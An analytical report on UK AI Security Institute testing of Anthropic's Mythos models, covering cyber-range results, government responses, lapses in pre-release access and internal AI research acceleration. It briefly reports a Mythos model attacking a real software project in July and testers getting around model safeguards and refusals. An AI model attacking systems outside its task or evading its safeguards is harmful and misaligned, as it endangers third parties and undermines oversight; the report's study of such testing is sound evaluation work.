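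Neither institute appears to have published when it received the model, but Anthropic's system card offers a clue about AISI. It describes results from an unnamed outside tester that closely resemble AISI's. In both, the model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network but failed on a range that simulated industrial equipment. If that tester was AISI, it had finished these runs by 7 April. It probably didn't get the model before Anthropic's own staff did, so it had six weeks at most. That is long enough for the light and standard tests in AISI's 2024 plan.

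It is less clear whether CAISI had early access to the model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, says AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing, so American bodies may have had the model early too. Anthropic told Axios that it had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department, but a briefing gives officials only the company's own account.

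### What AISI measured

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on short hacking challenges and longer simulated attacks. AISI sorts the challenges into four levels of difficulty. At the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI averaged five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. It described the results on these challenges as continued improvement and used "significant improvement" only for the simulated attacks.

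The main long test was The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 with the same number of attempts and the same limit of 100 million tokens.

Ten attempts per model is a small sample. If the two models were equally good and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would come from Mythos Preview about 11% of the time (10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18). The average number of steps is better evidence of a difference because it also uses the failed attempts.

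In May, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. It also gave a result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In April, the first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, the range with simulated industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure wasn't good evidence that it couldn't attack industrial systems.

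Project Glasswing's members received the newer version on 7 April, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. AISI's April results therefore came from a weaker model than the one companies were already using. AISI did not publish results on the released version until 36 days after its release. Ministers may have learned of them sooner, but their letter of 15 April refers only to the evaluation AISI had published by then.

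This result is awkward for pre-deployment testing because AISI did its work on time and still described the wrong version. AISI needed Anthropic to send the final version, or at least to explain how much the model had improved, so testing faster wouldn't have helped.

### What an undefended network leaves out

AISI's ranges had no active defenders, lacked many common security tools and didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The tests didn't show whether it could gain access by itself, stay hidden or beat a security team.

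Defenders could greatly reduce the success rate of a 32-step attack. Suppose they have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step. The attack would then get past them about 19% of the time (0.95³²), so a model that completes an undefended range in six of ten attempts would complete a defended one in about 12% of attempts. The 5% is invented, and a model told to avoid detection might behave differently. An attacker could also make up for a 12% success rate by targeting more companies.

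Some readers drew stronger conclusions from the results than AISI did. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that AISI had found the model unable to attack hardened networks reliably. AISI had not tested the model on any hardened networks, and wrote only that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack them. CyberScoop's *Federal CIO cautious on Anthropic’s Mythos despite planned rollout* (2026) reported a more careful response from Greg Barbaccia, the US government's chief information officer, who warned that laboratory results and live networks are very different things.

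The published evaluation also didn't check Anthropic's most alarming claim, that the model could find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. AISI listed the study of AI-driven searches for flaws in real systems as future work. So in April, ministers had an independent test of long attacks on simulated networks, but their evidence on zero-days came largely from Anthropic.

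### What the earlier work contributed

AISI had tracked hacking ability since 2023, and its charts go back to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from November 2022. It had started by asking chatbots questions, moved on to short challenges and then built the ranges, each time because the previous tests were becoming too easy for models. When Mythos Preview arrived, AISI already had The Last Ones and earlier models' results on it, so it could report that the model was six steps ahead of its nearest rival as well as good at hacking.

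AISI had also made its trend estimate, a doubling time of 4.7 months, in February, about two months before the announcement. The ministers' letter in April included a similar figure.

If Britain had not founded AISI until 7 April 2026, the new team could presumably have used public tests, but some were already useless. Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, on every attempt. CyberGym, in which models reproduce known flaws in real software from a short description, would have been more informative. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 83% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. The team could perhaps have repeated that test within days and told ministers that Mythos Preview was clearly better.

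A new team could hardly have found out in a week whether the model could take over a whole network, because that test needs a cyber range, which takes far longer to design and check. Even with a finished range, the team would have had to run Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 itself to match AISI's main comparisons. At ten attempts per model and 100 million tokens per attempt, those runs would have used up to 2 billion tokens before the team learned anything about the trend.

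The government could also have hired outside experts. The security company XBOW had ten of its experts test Mythos Preview and found that it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. This is the best argument that a state doesn't need its own standing team. But XBOW could make the comparison because it already had a benchmark and scores for older models, so someone still had to do routine testing in advance.

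A new institute might not have received the model. Anthropic wanted governments to know about it, and co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that the company had briefed the Trump administration, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). That makes it less likely that Anthropic would have refused a new institute. But The Decoder reported that the European Union apparently still had no access in May, so size and political importance were not enough to guarantee access. AISI's record of testing Anthropic's models since 2024 probably helped, though Anthropic hasn't said so.

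### Was it really a jump?

Some experts thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in AI, called the reaction "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Others recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had described GPT-2, which now looks very weak, as too dangerous to release. If these critics were right, there was no jump to detect, and AISI had passed an easier test than it seemed.

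Epoch AI's June review is the most careful attempt to settle this. It separates vulnerability discovery, which is finding a weakness in software, from exploit development, which is turning a known weakness into a working attack. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both.

To measure progress on exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The released version was about seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, at a level the old trend would have reached in November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, which helps explain why some people saw no great difference between the two companies' models.

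This supports AISI's findings but isn't independent of them, because Epoch AI's index includes AISI's own challenges and ranges, and the ranges are among the tests that contributed most to the seven-month lead. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two newer benchmarks that AISI didn't build, also contributed heavily, so the result doesn't depend on AISI's tests alone. Anthropic's own index of general ability also began to rise faster, at between 1.86 and 4.3 times its previous rate, depending on where the analysts placed the break in the trend. Anthropic acknowledged large error bars.

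The evidence on discovering vulnerabilities is much weaker. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The start-up AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

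Curl, a piece of software that many other programs use, was a hard test for Mythos Preview because it had been heavily audited and its maintainers had already searched it for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at this than the earlier tools. Results from one unusually clean codebase can't establish whether it was, but they are a reason not to treat every discovery in April as proof of a new ability.

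Cost is another reason for caution. In XBOW's test, Mythos Preview found about 92% of the vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 found about 88%. The gap looks wider when expressed as the number found for each one missed, which was about 11 for Mythos Preview and 7.5 for GPT-5.5. XBOW thought that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time would often produce equal or better results for less money.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, and that it was better at finding them mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws matter. That seems right, and it fits what AISI published in April, which was narrower than the claims made in public debate. AISI had claimed that the model was a step up in carrying out long attacks on weak networks, and its results for GPT-5.5 soon showed that a second company's model could do the same.

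### Did the findings change any decision?

Anthropic made the most important decision, which was to restrict the model's release, and stressed that its own safety policy hadn't required this. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, said that feedback from a small group of early users had been "overwhelmingly clear", according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). AISI may have been in that group. Anthropic considered outside testers' results in its overall risk assessment, but attributed the restricted release to its own test results.

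In Britain, the findings reached ministers quickly. Narayan said "We've taken action based on our findings" before AISI had published anything, though it isn't clear which action he meant. The first public step that clearly used the findings was the open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). In it, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had previously assessed. The letter also urged boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting.

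The letter was less precise than AISI's work. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, but AISI's estimate concerned only the length of cyber tasks. Doubling every four months also means an eightfold increase over a year, while AISI's February figure of 4.7 months means about a sixfold one. The ministers may have had a newer estimate, since Mythos Preview had beaten the February trend.

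The ministers advised businesses to install updates, keep backups and obtain Cyber Essentials, an existing government-backed certificate. They said these were the same measures they recommended against traditional attacks. AISI's results therefore seem to have made the advice more urgent and affected its timing, but barely changed its content. The results probably still mattered, because ministers would have had little reason to write to the country's businesses that week if AISI had found the model to be ordinary.

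The link to the money is weaker. In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (Jarvis, 2026), the minister announced the £90 million and a pledge for large companies to make cyber security a board responsibility. Fifteen days is a short time to find and approve £90 million, so officials had probably planned much of it before the model was announced. When he described the danger, Jarvis used the claim about thousands of zero-days, which came from Anthropic's testing. He mentioned AISI only to say that it had tested the model and was working with companies.

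In June a minister told the House of Lords that the government had responded to the risks AISI had examined by working with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers have an interest in showing that AISI is useful, but the dates and the text of the letter support the minister's account.

American officials moved faster, with less public evidence. Bessent and Powell met the bankers on the day of the announcement. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed that they had discussed the cyber risks with the bankers. CAISI might have given the Treasury private results beforehand, but nothing public shows that it did. The officials may well have acted on Anthropic's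 briefing alone. That was a reasonable basis for a meeting, since warning banks unnecessarily would do little harm, but it would be a poor basis for forcing a company to withdraw a product.

The administration's dispute with Anthropic made matters worse. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had designated the company a supply chain risk. AEI, a Washington think tank, partly blamed this for the administration being caught off guard. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that by mid-April the White House was negotiating to use the model while trying to blacklist the company. CISA, which many operators of power plants and banks rely on for warnings, still had no access in June, when Defense One (2026) cited a report that its access was imminent. The agency had also lost more than a third of its staff. Even an excellent CAISI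 evaluation would have gone to an understaffed agency that couldn't try the model itself.

The episode increased official interest in testing, and CAISI's new agreements followed in May and the executive order in June. But in May the Commerce Department, national security officials and opponents of regulation were still fighting over who should evaluate models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Mythos Preview became part of that dispute, but it didn't settle which of the three groups should receive a tester's warning.

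The toughest official action was the export controls on the successor models, imposed less than a week after Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. It is not publicly known whether a government test prompted the controls.

AISI had tested both successors before launch. In the Lords debate, one peer said that AISI had found ways around their safeguards, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed the testing but neither accepted nor disputed the rest. If the peer was right, AISI's warning reached the company in time but didn't stop the launch. The peer asked for a legal power to delay such releases, and the minister replied that the government would continue to rely on each sector's regulators.

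## What happens to readiness when voluntary access lapses?

AISI was able to test Mythos 5 before its June launch because Anthropic chose to share it. In September Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to AISI. The White House then asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them, and reportedly dropped the request by 11 October. As far as outsiders can tell, AISI lost early access to one or two models, with little lasting damage to its staff, tools and contacts. A lapse of several months would probably have done much more harm.

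### From the launch of Mythos 5.1 to the reversal

*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched the model on 1 September with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. Those partners were all American for the time being, but Anthropic said it was working with the US government to add others, including foreign ones, "as quickly as possible". On 9 September the Financial Times reported that AISI had not tested the model, although similar American organisations had. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic had never bypassed AISI before.

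The British government's public response was mild. The Cabinet Office told journalists that AISI was still working closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. Jones notes that AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week it came out. OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability "critical", so AISI could still examine one of the strongest models even though it missed another.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported the White House's request. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. That suggests Opus 5.5 also came out without a British test, but neither company had confirmed it.

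According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg the next day. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October. American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, adds that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had privately lobbied for the change, which also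 covered Google DeepMind. The September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the hold may have been wider than it first appeared.

Public sources don't show whether the AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested a new model before release since then. The best evidence that access has recovered is AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026). AISI tested both models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't do, so OpenAI almost certainly helped. But AISI did not state whether it received GPT-6.2 Astra before the launch, and no similar result seems to have appeared for a new Anthropic model. The reversal allowed developers to share models with AISI but did not require them to.

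### Why Washington asked

Stan reports that a senior US official told Politico the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. This is a sensible aim when a model is good at breaking into networks. But it is a better reason to delay foreign customers than foreign testers, who need the model for a few weeks and are trying to find its dangers. Still, each additional organisation with access slightly raises the risk of theft or accident. AISI had caused an accident in July, although no US official appears to have given that as a reason for the delay.

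The official also described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". That is hard to reconcile with the fact that earlier in the year AISI tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their June launch and GPT-6 Astra around its September release. Perhaps US agencies had already finished with those models, or nobody had enforced the policy.

A rule that the United States tests first could leave Britain's AISI no time before launch, even without forbidding it to test. Suppose a developer finishes a model 30 days before launch and US agencies use all 30 days. AISI would then receive the model on launch day. For AISI to get two weeks of pre-launch testing, the developer would have to delay the launch, US agencies would have to finish early, or the US and UK institutes would have to test at the same time, as they did in 2024.

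Washington had already restricted foreign access in June, when export controls barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the Commerce Department worried that people could get around the models' safeguards. The government later lifted the controls, and AISI was running Mythos 5 again by late July. That same month, the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). By September, developers therefore had good reason to treat a White House request as more than a suggestion.

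British officials seem to have worried less about Anthropic's intentions than about Washington becoming the only place where anyone reviewed frontier models, a fear Ruberry (2026) describes in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Others saw a "protectionist" trend among American developers. It is still uncertain how far Anthropic acted on its own. Butcher writes that a White House order prompted the company to restrict Mythos 5.1, but the restriction began more than three weeks before the request became public. American officials may have asked privately in August, or Anthropic may have guessed what they wanted.

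Earlier complaints about AISI's access were about its quality. In 2024 a critic argued that AISI had seen too little of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in April 2026 AISI's first published results on Mythos Preview described an older version than the one companies were using. In both cases AISI had a model to test, and it could have solved the problem with Anthropic directly. If September's loss of access came from the White House, the two could not have solved it themselves, because Anthropic's engineers don't decide US policy, whatever trust AISI may have earned from them through years of routine testing. If the Telegraph's account is right, a minister's lobbying restored access.

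### Seventeen days or thirty-two?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the lapse at 17 days, counting from the 24 September report of the White House request to the 11 October report of its reversal. Counting from 9 September, when the public first learned that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, gives 32 days. The 17-day figure measures how long a known government request covered both companies, but the 32-day figure better indicates how long AISI lacked access it would normally have had.

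Both figures rely on the dates of newspaper stories, so the actual request and reversal may each have come earlier. For Mythos 5.1, even 32 days is too short, because Anthropic launched it on 1 September and AISI would normally have received it before then. There is no public evidence that AISI has received it since.

The length matters because a longer lapse is more likely to include an important release. Suppose that companies make 12 major releases a year and that these arrive at random, independently of each other. The chance of at least one release in t days is then

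1 − e^(−12t/365),

where e is about 2.718. The last column of the table makes the further assumption that one release in ten is a capability jump.

| Lapse | Days | Chance of at least one major release | Chance of at least one jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the reported request (24 September) | 17 | 43% | 5% |
| From the first reported withholding (9 September) | 32 | 65% | 10% |
| From the launch of Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | 40 | 73% | 12% |
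| A longer, hypothetical lapse | 90 | 95% | 26% |

A government that loses access for three months will therefore almost certainly miss a major model, and it has a one-in-four chance of missing a jump in capability. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how bad the consequences would be, but few ministers would be comfortable with it after Mythos Preview.

These numbers are illustrative, and their weakest assumption is that releases arrive at random. Anthropic and OpenAI launched five models between 1 and 22 September: Mythos 5.1, Astra, Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna. At 12 releases a year, the average would be fewer than one in three weeks. Some of the five may not count as major, but releases clearly also cluster. If the same 12 releases came in six pairs, the chance of at least one release in 17 days would fall from 43% to 24%, but testers who missed any would miss two models at once.

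Lapses don't start at random either. A government is most likely to ask for a hold when it knows a powerful model is coming, so the table understates the danger. On the other hand, the table counts releases from every company, while the September request reportedly covered only two.

A lapse can also affect models that come out after it ends. If AISI normally gets a model four weeks before release, a 17-day lapse shortens the test of any model that comes out during the lapse or in the following four weeks. The chance of at least one release in that 45-day period is 77%. AISI would still have some time to test every model, since the lapse is shorter than four weeks. But it would lose up to 17 days of a 28-day test, which might leave too little time for the slower work with human experts.

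### What AISI would lose first

Nobody appears to have measured how quickly a testing institute deteriorates without access. The order of decline below is inferred, and the autumn lapse was too short to test most of it.

| Asset | When it would start to suffer | Evidence from autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early sight of new models | At once | Observed: AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before launch |
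| Current baselines | When the first untested model comes out | Partly observed: AISI has published no known score for Mythos 5.1 |
| Elicitation skill | After several months | Inferred: AISI kept testing other models |
| Contacts with developers | After several months to a year | Inferred: some joint work continued |
| Staff | After a year or more, unless they expect the lapse to last | Inferred: no known departures because of the lapse |

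When access lapses, a government immediately loses early sight of new models, because its access to earlier ones doesn't carry over. AISI's experience with Mythos 5 might have helped it guess what Mythos 5.1 could do, but a guess based on the previous model fails when capability jumps. Britain also lost the chance to find weaknesses in the safeguards in time for Anthropic to fix them before launch. That matters less for a model with few users, all of whom Anthropic had approved.

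The baselines would deteriorate more slowly. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 9% in 17 days and 17% in 32 days, increases that AISI would have difficulty detecting with its tests. In 90 days it grows by 55%. AISI's estimate of the trend doesn't depend heavily on any single model, so missing one usually does little harm. The danger is missing a model that breaks the trend. If AISI had lost access to Anthropic's models in April, it would not have measured the jump until it tested GPT-5.5, which could do much the same things. Access to several developers' models therefore helps protect against missing a jump, but a government request that covers all of them removes that protection.

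Elicitation skill depends on practice, and AISI had plenty of it in the autumn. It published its simulation study of GPT-6 Astra in the middle of the lapse. In October it released research on whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information, according to the AI Security Institute. But the testers got no practice with the particular faults of Anthropic's newest model. They would probably notice the loss only after missing two or three models in a row, when the software they had tuned for Mythos 5 no longer suited its successors.

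AISI also kept improving its tools. The Astra tests it published in December used a new cyber range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company network whose design had gone through a security review. AISI did not plant a way in, so a model has to find one. That makes the range more realistic than The Last Ones, which has a deliberate attack path. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy, although AISI considered it the hardest range it had built. Engineers can keep building harder tests during a lapse, but without strong models to try them on, they can't easily tell whether the tests are hard enough. AISI could use OpenAI's models for this while it waited for Anthropic's.

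Contacts are harder to observe from outside. On 23 October, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its inquiry into why Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July, and Anthropic has published its own analysis of the incident. This suggests the two were still talking, though they could have done much of the work separately. Contacts would fade as engineers changed jobs and developers found other testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point to growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. If one of these competitors took AISI's usual place in a developer's launch schedule, AISI might not get it back even if Washington changed its mind.

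Staff would probably stay longest because the government pays them whether or not a developer shares its models. AISI's former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had left by the time of the reversal, but nothing suggests that he left because of it. Whether staff expect access to return could matter more than how long it lapses. A tester who joined to work on unreleased models might stay through a 90-day gap but resign within a week if the government announced that access would never return.

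The assets that AISI loses quickly are also the quickest to recover. It regains its early view of new models as soon as a developer shares one before release, and it can fill gaps in its baselines by testing the missed models later, if it can get them. Experienced testers take far longer to replace. A short lapse is therefore dangerous mainly while it lasts, but a long one also weakens the institute for some time afterwards.

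AISI kept ministers' attention throughout. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read parts of its letter to a committee of MPs and called the institute "a global asset", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The letter warned that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though AISI was highly uncertain about this. Burnham also told the MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. AISI could still advise him on the general direction of AI without seeing every new model. But if he had asked in September what Mythos 5.1 could do, it would have had to rely largely on Anthropic and on whatever the Americans were willing to share.

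### Testing after release

The simplest fallback is to test a model once it is on sale. AISI already does this for some models, and it could have started on Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna on 22 September. If AISI kept to its 2024 plan, ministers would get first results a week or two after release, and fuller ones after two to four weeks.

For an ordinary model, this delay is probably tolerable, because the developer has its own safeguards and can withdraw a closed model if testers find something alarming. But the public version will refuse many of the requests testers need to make, so AISI would need either the developer's help or enough time to get around the refusals. If it relied on the public version alone, it might mistake a good safeguard for a lack of ability, which would be a serious error because criminals might later find a way around the safeguard.

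The fallback of testing after release does not work for models that never go on general sale. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, AISI could not open an account as a customer. Companies and governments are most likely to restrict the models they consider most dangerous, so this fallback is least likely to be available for the models a government most needs to test. Anthropic also restricted Mythos Preview in April, but AISI had already tested it.

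AISI's pause in its riskiest cyber tests would also have been an obstacle in September. Even if the institute had received a copy of Mythos 5.1 on launch day, it might have had to wait several weeks to run the most important tests.

### Results from allies

AISI could also ask CAISI what it had found. The two institutes have shown that they can work together quickly. On 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It compares the model with the leading American models and with GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model for hacking.

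| Test | Kimi K3 | Best US models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: average steps completed, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |
| ExploitBench: score | 32% | not given here | 24% |
| ExploitBench: tasks where the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | not given here |

ExploitBench is a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is the ability to run any code on the target. The gap of 20 tasks is too large to be due to chance. Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven.

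This is probably the best example so far of the provisional answer that ministers would want in an emergency. Within a week, two governments could tell that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models but ahead of other open models. But Moonshot's hosting allowed only some of the usual tests, and the estimate of the model's overall hacking ability relied entirely on ExploitBench. UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary.

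The arrangement is much less certain to work for an American model during a dispute over access. Both governments wanted to know about Kimi K3, and neither needed to protect a company of its own. In September the American government itself was asking developers to keep models from Britain. It could still have shared CAISI's conclusions without the model, and it would have had good reason to if the US review had found a serious danger to British networks. There is no public evidence of whether it shared them. Even if it had, AISI could not have checked whether the Americans had used enough computing time or read the transcripts carefully.

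Other allies could not have filled the gap. AISI agreed to work more closely with the Australian institute in May and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. These partners can share methods and research, but Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, so, like Britain, they had no access to it. A network of about ten countries gives its members little protection when they all depend on models from one country.

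### Open-weight models

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from the AI Security Institute (AISI) once it has a copy, so testers can rely on such models for practice. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how much testers can also learn from them about the frontier. AISI ran each model five times on 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten times on The Last Ones. It then matched each model to the earlier closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their releases.

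On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a lag of four months. On the cyber ranges, it matched Opus 4.5 (November 2025), a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and further behind on The Last Ones. AISI based its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag on these comparisons. It considers the results from the ranges weaker evidence because it has so few of them.

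Kimi K3 fits this estimate reasonably well. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones in July, against 16 for Opus 4.6, which was then about five months old. Kimi K3 also completed the range once, which Opus 4.6 never did, so the match isn't exact.

If the length of task that the best closed models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best open models can complete tasks only about 36% to 55% as long (2^(−7/4.7) to 2^(−4/4.7)). A tester with access only to open models would therefore have to multiply the task length they measure by two or three to estimate what the best closed models can do. That might be good enough in a year of steady progress, but after a jump the multiplier would be wrong, and the tester couldn't tell from the open models. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

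The estimate also covers only hacking, so a government can't use it to judge how far open models trail in biology. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result, so the true lag may be somewhat shorter.

Open models are much better for training staff. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), one run of The Last Ones range with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. New testers could use open models to learn to set up a range, fix faults and check transcripts without permission from any developer, although they would not learn the faults of the newest closed models.

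The lag between closed and open models also gives defenders time to prepare, but they lose some of that time if AISI can't access the closed model. If the lag stays at 4 to 7 months and Mythos 5.1 can do something no earlier model could, an open model with the same ability would appear between January and April 2027. If nobody had told the British government about the ability, and AISI hadn't already found it in another closed model, AISI might first measure it in a model that criminals could already download.

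## Would testing before release catch a jump inside a company?

Even with its access restored, AISI would normally see a new model only when the developer was preparing to release it. By then the company's own staff may have been using it for weeks. This delay matters little if the main danger is misuse, because criminals usually can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it. It matters much more if the model is good at AI research, because the company can immediately use it to help develop a stronger successor. Tests before release would probably catch a jump in hacking ability in time to warn people, but they would miss the start of a jump driven by AI doing AI research.

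### From training to release

Companies often use a new model themselves before they sell it, a practice called internal deployment. Government testers usually arrive after it has begun.

| Stage | What the developer does | Government testers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Improves the model and saves checkpoints | Normally absent |
| Internal deployment | Lets staff use a version for coding and research | Normally absent |
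| Preparation for release | Finishes the safeguards and runs final tests | Usually enter here, if invited |
| Limited release | Gives the model to selected partners | May still be testing |
| General release | Sells the model to the public | Can test it as customers |

The stages overlap because a developer can keep training a model while its staff use an earlier version. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, and the company gave a better version to selected partners 42 days later, on 7 April.

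If the US order of June 2026 had already applied and officials had used all 30 days, they would have received the model on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using it. AISI's plan allows one to two weeks for a light test with checking, so the first results would have arrived 19 to 26 days after internal use began.

Testing on 24 February would have avoided that delay, but the testers would have measured a weaker model than the one Anthropic released. A government that tests only once will miss either some of the internal use or some of the later improvement. It would have to test repeatedly to cover both.

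Mythos Preview is only one case, and the dates of first internal use for most other models don't seem to be public. So governments can't easily tell how late their testing usually comes.

In January 2025, the non-profit METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage AI risk. It wanted companies to monitor their own use of AI better, disclose dangerous capabilities even in unreleased models, and protect whistleblowers. It accepted that companies needn't share everything, since openness sometimes conflicts with security.

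### AI research inside Anthropic

Anthropic was using its most capable models extensively for internal research and engineering, according to its August 2026 Risk Report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Claude was writing a "large majority" of the company's production code.

Research involves deciding what to try as well as writing code. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. But even if the true August figure was half that, the share grew more than thirteenfold in six months.

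In an earlier, direct test of research judgement, Anthropic took difficult points from real research sessions and measured whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher had. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3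 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thought other causes had contributed in late 2025.

The main measurement came from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

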